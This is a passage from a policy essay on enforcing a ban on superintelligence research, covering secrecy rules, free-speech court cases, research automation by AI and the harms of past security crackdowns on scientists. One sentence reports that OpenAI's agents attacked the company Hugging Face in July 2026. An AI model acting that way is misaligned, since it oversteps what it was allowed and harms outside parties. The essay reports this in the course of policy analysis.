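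Scher warns that governments could misuse many of his measures for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that inspectors could leak what they learn. Well-meaning officials could also apply the rules badly and stop harmless work. He considers whistleblower protection fairly safe and thinks some of the other measures would need extremely careful design.

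Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement they propose could help an authoritarian government, because it involves tracking researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That reply will persuade only readers who think companies are likely to build one, since anyone else would be accepting the certain harm of surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that is only speculative.

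### Forbidding researchers to share ideas

Some people think even this proposal leaves researchers too free. They made this argument in July 2026 in response to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group believes people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't prevent it. Its plan mostly regulates very large computing clusters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, said that the ideas would have to be completely public.

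A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, wanted almost the opposite. The commenter argued that if researchers can talk freely, someone will probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and limits on data centres would then be no help. The commenter therefore proposed restricting advanced AI knowledge to people with a security clearance, who would sign a statement that passing it on is a serious crime. The United States and China would also each keep officials and researchers permanently in the other's laboratories.

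The commenter's main evidence was that Google published the transformer and OpenAI and Anthropic then built their businesses on it. Secrecy would slow research drastically, which the commenter saw as most of its benefit. The commenter thought it would be even better to close the AI companies and make it illegal to invest in a new one, to pay an AI researcher or to train as one. The commenter put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control at 98% if the leading companies carried on roughly as they have so far. Someone who believes that will accept almost any restriction, while someone who puts the risk at 5% will weigh the harms of restrictions very differently.

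One of the scenario's authors, replying for the AI Futures Project, agreed that such limits would have some benefits and was open to them if they gained enough political support. But the author worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was, or whether a company's safety claims were sound. Another commenter asked what would keep the deal stable once officials from both countries had seen a very efficient algorithm in each other's laboratories, since either government could then use it in secret. The first commenter answered that secrecy would gain time, but expected that extinction would probably follow within three years even if only Washington and Beijing had the algorithm.

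Much of this disagreement depends on how likely a breakthrough on modest hardware is. A third commenter defended the scenario by arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to stumble on superintelligence. If that is right, limits on large clusters would provide most of a ban's protection, and silencing researchers would add little. But the 90% figure describes improvements to current methods, and the harder view is chiefly about methods that nobody has discovered yet.

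Other critics think a publication ban would make a catastrophe more likely. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a LessWrong post, responds to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The post warns that under a ban an underground laboratory might take the lead, and that it would know less about safety because safety researchers could no longer publish either. Safety research might also slow down by orders of magnitude. The post presents this as a serious objection for anyone who puts the risk of disaster between 10% and 90%, because a badly designed ban could raise it.

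Some safety research can also make AI more capable. Researchers who wanted AI systems to follow human wishes developed a method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. OpenAI used this method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. Under Article VIII, the Research Controls division would have to decide whether work like that was safety research or a way to make general-purpose AI more capable. If the division were cautious, it would stop some of the research that is supposed to make the ban unnecessary one day.

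Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that governments can contain the knowledge. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the skills needed to build capable models are already widespread, and that stopping their further spread would take unprecedented international cooperation. They also expect that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations would reduce competition and make society more vulnerable to the failure of any one of them. They favour building defences against misuse instead. Their case rests partly on their view that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies, and that superintelligence in the usual sense is not a useful way to think about AI.

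Secrecy would also remove one of inspectors' best clues. Flyorov could infer something from the physicists' silence because they had published until then. If no AI researcher were allowed to publish, inspectors couldn't notice when a team went quiet. A government would probably gain more from banning the publication of a few methods, such as ways to train large models on scattered chips, than from banning all AI publications.

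### What the courts decided about dangerous ideas

An American law against sharing AI research would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, even if the law implemented a treaty. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement can't override constitutional rights.

The best-known test is *United States v. The Progressive*. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no clearance, worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article in 1979. The government sued, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data even though Morland had put the information together himself.

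On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren temporarily forbade the magazine to publish. He didn't think the article would let just anyone build a hydrogen bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously harm free speech, but that wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reason in much the same way, and at least one American judge has found such reasoning convincing.

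The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in the same city printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had put together much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. Warren's order lasted less than six months. No higher court decided whether Congress can make an idea secret when a private citizen has thought of it independently, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the question is still open.

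*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* is a closer parallel to AI research because it concerned computer code. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The government classed encryption software as a weapon under its export rules and told him he would need a licence to publish, because foreigners could read anything he put online. He sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that source code is a form of speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional.

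In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. It objected mainly that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no effective review by a judge. It stressed that its decision was narrow and did not protect all software. The court withdrew the ruling a few months later to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules before the new hearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a binding decision. In 2000 another appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not say how much regulation the amendment would permit.

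Scher and colleagues cite the old encryption controls as a precedent for restricting research. The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption for years, but they are a poor model for a new law because the government gave up most of them while it was losing in court.

These cases leave Congress more room to ban experiments than to ban discussion of them. A law against training a certain kind of model regulates conduct, as rules on handling dangerous viruses do, and would probably survive a court challenge. Courts would be much more likely to strike down the parts of Article VIII on teaching and publishing. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful training to foreign terrorist groups, but it emphasised that people could still speak freely if they acted independently of those groups. That reasoning might justify punishing someone for coaching a foreign AI project that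 broke the ban, but it would not obviously justify punishing someone for lecturing to students in the United States.

The commenter's proposal for signed secrecy agreements has a stronger legal basis, at least for people who choose to sign. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his earnings from a book he had published without the agency review he had agreed to, although the government did not claim that the book revealed any secrets. A government could demand the same promise from anyone seeking work at a monitored laboratory. It could not easily impose one on a university researcher who had never asked for access, and who might well rediscover a method from published papers, as Morland did with the hydrogen bomb.

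### When AI systems do the research

All of these measures assume that AI research depends on a small number of people. That assumption was easier to defend in November 2025, when Scher and colleagues wrote that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

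Anthropic measured that share itself, using its own models to make the ratings, and a company that sells AI has a reason to find that its product is good at research. Claude also still worked under human supervision when it "led" a task. But the share rose so much in six months, from under 1%, that correcting a moderate error would still leave an increase.

OpenAI gave a similar account the same month. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to work on, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human help.

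In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, and the best models have improved since, but the test suggests that judgement about what to study and which results to believe was still scarce in mid-2026. A personnel control would try to reach people with that judgement.

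Tadepalli's figures can show roughly how automation would weaken a ban. Suppose people lead some of the research and AI systems lead the rest without taking up any of the people's time. If AI leads 90% of the work, it adds nine times as much research as each person does, so one lawbreaker achieves as much as ten did before. The table shows how much more efficient AI would become over five years of a ban, for the low and high ends of Scher's guess about how much human effort would remain.

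| Share of research led by AI | Output per person | Efficiency gain, 10% of human effort remains | Efficiency gain, 1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 times | 1.05 times |
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.6 times | 1.06 times |
| 90% | 10 | 6 times | 1.5 times |
| 99% | 100 | 57 times | 6 times |

At Anthropic's reported share, automation would hardly matter. At 99%, a hundredfold gain would be expected without a ban, and a ban that had removed nine-tenths of human researchers would prevent only part of it. The table probably overstates the danger somewhat, because lawbreakers with few chips could not run as many AI researchers or experiments as a large company can. The table also leaves out full automation, when the number of people would no longer limit the research at all.

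Automation would also make a secret project harder to notice. A government that needed ten researchers instead of five hundred would leave a much smaller gap in the job market and have far fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher notes that secret research now requires both experts and chips, but will require only chips once AI systems are good enough. He therefore regards hidden data centres as the hardest problem in enforcing a ban.

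Hardly anyone objects to monitoring AI systems on grounds of privacy or freedom, which is an advantage over monitoring people. Inspectors could read everything a model wrote on a monitored chip, and AI could help them by checking code for signs of prohibited research. Scher also suggests preventing models from learning to do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. These controls on machines would gradually have to replace interviews and employment records.

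Controls on researchers would not cover models that people had already downloaded. The 16 H100 chips that the draft would let anyone keep unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters. If companies release the weights of a model that can do AI research before a ban begins, a small group could run it on those chips without hiring any researcher the inspectors knew about.

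## Costs to researchers and to science

From 2018 to 2022, a US Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage led to charges against about 150 people, including nearly two dozen academics. None of the professors was charged with economic espionage. In a 2021 survey, half of the scientists of Chinese descent said they feared government surveillance. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence want AI research to slow down, so some of the usual complaints about security controls wouldn't trouble them. They would still have reason to care if the controls drove away safety researchers, punished people for their ancestry or outlasted the danger.

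### Gellhorn and Shils

Gellhorn, a law professor at Columbia University, based *Security, Loyalty, and Science* (1950) on two years of research and many interviews with scientists, administrators and defence officials. He accepted that some secrecy was necessary but thought the government had underestimated how much harm secrecy did. He argued that discoveries often come from chance contact between people working on different problems, and that classification keeps those people apart. He also argued that other countries will find the same facts sooner or later, so in the long run a nation is safer if it stays ahead than if it hides what it knows. He wanted officials to classify research without hesitation if its only use was military, but not merely because it had some military use.

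Some scientists inside the weapons programme agreed. One was Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who had helped run the Atomic Energy Commission's declassification work from the start. He quoted a committee that did not believe concealing science could help national security in the long term (Manley, 1950).

Gellhorn also argued that a refused clearance could ruin a young scientist's career, yet the Commission at that time gave applicants no hearing. Investigators looked at opinions and friendships as well, which taught scientists that it was safest to have no opinions. He thought this "fear of the smear", together with the ban on publishing, was already making it hard to recruit scientists. He proposed that officials require clearances only for jobs they had listed as sensitive, and judge disloyalty by what a person had done. He also wanted accused employees to get detailed charges and, where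 possible, learn who had accused them.

In *The Torment of Secrecy* (1956), the sociologist Edward Shils accepted that the Soviet threat and the spies were real, but he was more interested in why Americans had gone so far in response. *Secrecy*, a history written for a federal commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, quotes his definition of secrecy as "the compulsory withholding of knowledge, reinforced by the prospect of sanctions for disclosure". Shils thought a free society had to balance secrecy against privacy and publicity, and that the United States did this badly because it valued privacy too little. According to Partisan Review's *Liberalism and Conservatism* (1958), his explanation was that immigrants and old families competed to prove their patriotism, and that a populist tradition led Americans to see anyone with power or education as a possible conspirator. Fukuyama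 writes in *The American Way of Secrecy* that Shils believed the resulting loyalty checks "hurt the delicate tissue which binds our society together".

His remedy was several centres of power, such as courts, universities and the civil service, that respected one another's independence. He admired the English, whose habits of restraint and mutual trust had kept them calmer about communism. But that trust had also led British officials to vouch for Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy.

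Defenders of secrecy can reply that the weapons laboratories did excellent science. Los Alamos tested a thermonuclear device in 1952. Its staff published an algorithm in 1953 that scientists still use to simulate complex systems, and two of its physicists detected the neutrino in 1956. In the Soviet Union, Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm proposed the tokamak, the leading design for a fusion reactor, while working on bombs at Arzamas-16.

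This shows that good research is possible under secrecy, but it doesn't test Gellhorn's claim that secrecy slows research. The laboratories had enormous budgets and some of the best physicists alive, and Los Alamos allowed free discussion inside the fence, which Gellhorn thought was the freedom that mattered. Nobody knows how fast the laboratories would have worked in the open.

Patents provide better evidence on speed. During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders kept the inventions out of public view but also reduced the number of later inventions that built on them. Companies that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields. Gellhorn would have counted this as a loss, but supporters of a ban would want the same effect on methods for training more capable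 AI.

### The China Initiative

In American law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* examined a random sample of 136 cases, with 187 defendants, brought under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2015. It found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely as others to be innocent. The ratio is approximate because the study inferred ethnicity from names and innocence from how cases ended. A later study by the same author, Andrew Kim, covered cases up to 2020. According to MIT Technology Review, it found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged under the act and significantly less likely to be convicted.

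The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018. Officials had good reason to worry about Chinese spying. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal trade secrets (USC U.S.-China Institute). In January 2022 the FBI's director said the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology, and was opening a new one about every 12 hours (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025).

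The department never published a complete list of cases or defined what belonged in the programme. The magazine's reporters therefore compiled their own database from court records and published it in December 2021.

| China Initiative, to December 2021 | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases | 77 |
| Defendants | about 150 |
| Defendants of Chinese heritage | nearly 90% |
| Cases with charges under the Economic Espionage Act | 19 (25%) |
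| Cases about research integrity, such as undisclosed foreign ties | 23 (30%) |
| Defendants convicted by then | about a quarter |

The conviction rate looks worse than it was, because many cases were still open and some defendants were in China, where American courts couldn't try them. The charges are more revealing. The programme was meant to counter espionage, but it had brought more cases about research integrity than under the Economic Espionage Act, and most of the 19 cases under that act were for ordinary theft of trade secrets.

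Two counts of what happened to the academics seem to conflict. Rowe, a law professor at the University of Virginia, found that almost all the prosecuted professors had been convicted of something, though none had been charged with economic espionage. Law360's *'Overheated'* found that more of the academics' cases had ended in dismissal than in conviction, and that most of the charges concerned paperwork errors or false statements. The two counts probably covered different people, since prosecutors dropped several cases in July 2021 against visiting researchers, who were not professors. Both counts also predate a 2024 appeals court ruling that threw out the last remaining conviction of Feng Tao, a chemist in Kansas.

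Some prosecutions did lasting harm to researchers' work even though they ended in dismissal or acquittal. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 371 days after his arrest. He has since moved to a research topic with less obvious commercial use and avoids contact with students and researchers from China. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. His research group is now smaller, and he no longer takes on people from China.

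Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the programme in February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) defended the prosecutors' motives but accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with Chinese ties. He also accepted that the grant cases could discourage research. From then on, his division would supervise such cases and consider whether the researcher had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered and whether it affected national or economic security.

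Administrative inquiries probably affected more scientists than the prosecutions. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began asking universities about grant holders' foreign ties. The journal *Science* reported in 2023 that the agency had questioned universities about 246 scientists, of whom 103 had lost their jobs. Most were Asian, and few faced criminal charges.

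In January 2026 Congress dropped a proposal to revive the China Initiative after 82 groups backed a campaign against it (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). Five months later, lawyers quoted in NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* said a similar effort was under way without the name. One said officials now preferred civil enforcement, and that it attracted less attention than a trial and worked better.

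### Surveys and migration studies

Several research teams have tried to measure how this affected science. The Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group, ran a survey with the University of Arizona. Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed professors of Chinese descent and used the addresses on published papers to track departures. Flynn and colleagues (2024) studied the careers of ethnically Chinese students and scientists. Jia and colleagues (2024) compared scientists with co-authors in China to scientists with co-authors in other foreign countries.

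| Study | Sample | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of 100 and University of Arizona | 1,949 scientists at 83 universities, 2021 | 51% of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, against 12% of others |
| Xie and colleagues, survey | 1,304 professors, winter of 2021–22 | 72% did not feel safe as researchers; 61% had thought about leaving the country |
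| Xie and colleagues, departures | Addresses on papers, 2010–2021 | Departures rose by 75% after the programme began; two-thirds of those who left went to China |
| Flynn and colleagues | Careers and publications, mainly 2016–2019 | Students 16% less likely to start an American doctorate, and graduates 4% less likely to stay; output of scientists in the US down 2–6% |
| Jia and colleagues | More than 113,000 scientists, 2010–2021 | Output fell for those with Chinese co-authors relative to the others, especially after adjusting for the papers' impact |

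The surveys show that many scientists were afraid, but they don't show how many more were afraid than before 2018. An advocacy group distributed the survey of professors, and worried people were probably more likely to answer it. The fear also predated the programme. UAFCHA (2022), a presentation by Chinese-heritage faculty at the University of Arizona, describes a general fear of being wrongly charged and names four scientists as examples. Two of them, Sherry Chen and Xiaoxing Xi, were arrested in 2014 and 2015, before the programme began.

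Samson claims the programme accelerated departures of Chinese-born scientists from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021. But the programme didn't exist for the first eight of those years. Growth of about 10% a year would produce the same rise, and would increase departures by a third over any three years. The older trend could therefore explain a good part of the 75% increase. The pandemic, new visa restrictions, attacks on Asian Americans and better-funded Chinese universities could explain more of it.

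The comparison by Jia and colleagues is the most convincing, because the pandemic disrupted both groups. But it measures the effect of the NIH inquiries and the wider suspicion, and can't isolate the effect of the Justice Department's 77 cases. A fall in output of a few per cent is modest for science as a whole, but the scientists who lost their jobs were harmed far more.

### Russia's hypersonics researchers

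Russia has prosecuted scientists who study the flow of air around objects moving at more than five times the speed of sound, a field it considers a military priority. Three of them worked at the Khristianovich Institute in Novosibirsk. Police arrested Anatoly Maslov, a leading researcher, in June 2022; Alexander Shiplyuk, the institute's director, that August; and Valery Zvegintsev, who had founded one of its laboratories, in April 2023. All three faced treason charges. According to Reuters, investigators suspected Shiplyuk of handing over secrets at a 2017 conference in China, but he said the information was freely available online.

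In May 2023 their colleagues published an open letter, a risky act in wartime Russia. They wrote that the accused men had given conference talks, published papers and joined international projects, as the state had encouraged them to do. They said the institute's experts had repeatedly checked the materials and found nothing secret. They feared that any article or lecture might now lead to a treason charge, and they no longer understood how to do their jobs. By their account, the best students were refusing to join them, young staff were leaving science, and some lines of research were closing because people were afraid to work on them.

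A court in St Petersburg sentenced Maslov to 14 years in May 2024, and one in Moscow sentenced Shiplyuk to 15 years that September. Zvegintsev had not yet received a verdict. Two aerodynamics specialists near Moscow, Anatoly Gubanov and Valery Golubkin, had each received 12 years over reports for a European project on a hypersonic passenger aircraft.

The trials were closed, so outsiders can't rule out that one of these men passed on a secret. But it is hard to believe that the institute's checks failed in every case. Either the checks were worthless or the security service later applied a different standard, and a researcher could not have protected himself either way.

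The case also shows how fear can undermine a government's own goals. Russia wanted hypersonic weapons, but according to the open letter it was losing the young people who might have developed them.

### Which costs would matter under a ban

Much of this damage would be welcome in restricted AI research, because the purpose of the law would be to slow the field. It would slow if students avoided it as legally dangerous, or if follow-on invention dropped in the way Gross found. Gellhorn's main argument, that a country should stay ahead and not hide what it knows, would not persuade someone who thinks the lead itself is the danger.

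Controls on AI research could also drive away safety researchers, whose work would still be needed under a ban. Chen did nothing illegal but changed topics to avoid trouble, and the young engineers in Novosibirsk left their institute. A researcher who studies how to keep AI systems under control uses many of the methods that a ban would restrict, so she would have as much reason to leave as someone designing a better training method. Gellhorn also warned that secrecy was preventing universities from training nuclear scientists in large numbers. A ban on AI research could create the same problem, because inspectors and safety researchers would still need to learn the subject.

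Losing researchers would matter most if they went to countries outside the agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, by a former White House official for research security, points out that a scientist denied government funding still has the idea and now has a reason to take it elsewhere. Its best-known example is the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. It also says that Kai Chen, who worked on ChatGPT, moved to Canada after being denied a US green card.

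Migration to China, the main destination in the study by Xie and colleagues, would be less of a problem if China joined the ban. In the study by Flynn and colleagues, students who avoided the United States tended to choose other English-speaking countries, whose governments would probably join too. But the Federation also lists India and the Persian Gulf among the places where demand for AI talent is growing. A single wealthy government there that did not join could attract enough people to matter.

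Ethnic profiling would be wrong even if it helped enforcement, and in AI it would affect a large part of the workforce. Just Security cites a finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. If the same share applied to the roughly 4,000 technical staff of the leading American companies, about 1,500 people would come under suspicion. If a tenth of them left for a country outside the ban, that country would gain about 150 experienced researchers, as many people as David Luan thought he could trust to build a frontier model.

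### Powers that outlast the emergency

Governments usually gain powers over people while a danger is visible and frightening. An agency then hires staff to use those powers, and secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to judge whether the powers are still needed. Officials have little reason to give up a power, because they will be blamed if something then goes wrong and hardly ever lose their jobs for keeping it too long. Moynihan argued that secrecy also lets a president avoid asking Congress for approval it would refuse.

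A similar process may have begun in AI. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that American officials overreach after each scare, retreat under criticism and keep some of the control they gained. He thinks AI could make this control last longer than before, because a government could use the most advanced systems to monitor everyone else's. He also expects outside safety experts to lose influence once the important information is classified. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the independent groups METR and Redwood Research investigated. Leicht fears that next time an intelligence agency with less expertise would investigate instead.

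Some controls on scientists have ended or been scaled back. The Army stopped censoring mail at Los Alamos, the courts narrowed the State Department's power over passports, and the Department of Energy cut its polygraph programme by about nine-tenths. The China Initiative lasted little more than three years. Controls seem to end when they inconvenience many people or when those affected can complain in public, and to last longer when they apply to a small group under secrecy, as the controls on Restricted Data have since 1946.

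Expiry dates can help end surveillance powers, though slowly. In 2001 Congress gave the FBI wider access to business records under a clause due to lapse at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing it, and from 2006 a secret court let the government use it to collect the records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls. The public found out from a leak in 2013. An independent board then reported that it could not find one terrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference. Congress ended the mass collection in 2015, and the clause lapsed in March 2020, more than fourteen years after its original expiry date.

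A ban on superintelligence would be harder to end than a campaign against spies because it has no obvious end point. Its supporters would want the enforcement powers to last as long as superintelligence remained dangerous, possibly for decades. Letting the powers expire sooner would weaken the ban, but an expiry date would protect nobody if legislators renewed the powers automatically.

### Would safeguards limit the harm?

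Supporters of a ban can reply that these are failures of badly designed programmes. They would define the forbidden research narrowly, have independent bodies oversee enforcement and let software do most of the checking.

The China Initiative also started with a narrow purpose, but it drifted into prosecuting people over grant paperwork because an undisclosed affiliation is much easier to prove than espionage. Officials enforcing a ban would have the same temptation, since proving that someone had advanced the frontier would take months of expert work, while proving that she had left a side project off a form might take a day. A narrow law would need an equally narrow rule about when to prosecute paperwork violations. Olsen adopted such a rule when he told prosecutors to consider intent and go easier on people who corrected their own mistakes.

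Independent judges protected some of the American scientists by acquitting Hu and overturning Tao's conviction, whereas Russian courts convicted Maslov and Shiplyuk behind closed doors. But judges see a case only after an arrest, and most of the people the NIH asked about never went to court. Oversight would therefore have to cover the decision to open an investigation, and compensating people who turned out to be innocent would give agencies a reason to be careful. Shils's separate centres of power would also have to exist in every country that joined. China has no independent courts that could overrule its security services, so an AI researcher there would depend on the good judgement of the officials investigating her.

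In 2015 the FBI arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, because investigators thought he had sent China the design of a restricted device called a pocket heater. Other physicists saw that his drawings showed something else, and prosecutors dropped the charges within four months. A competent reviewer, human or automated, could have caught the mistake before the arrest. Software can also check code on a monitored cluster without using the programmer's name or birthplace.

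It would help less in cases like those in Novosibirsk, where the dispute was over what counted as secret. The draft agreement's definition of restricted research could also change suddenly, so an AI researcher whose experiment had passed an automated check would need a guarantee that nobody could prosecute her for it later under a new definition. The draft could easily provide this by protecting anyone who had relied on an approval in good faith, though how well the guarantee worked would depend on the courts that enforced it.
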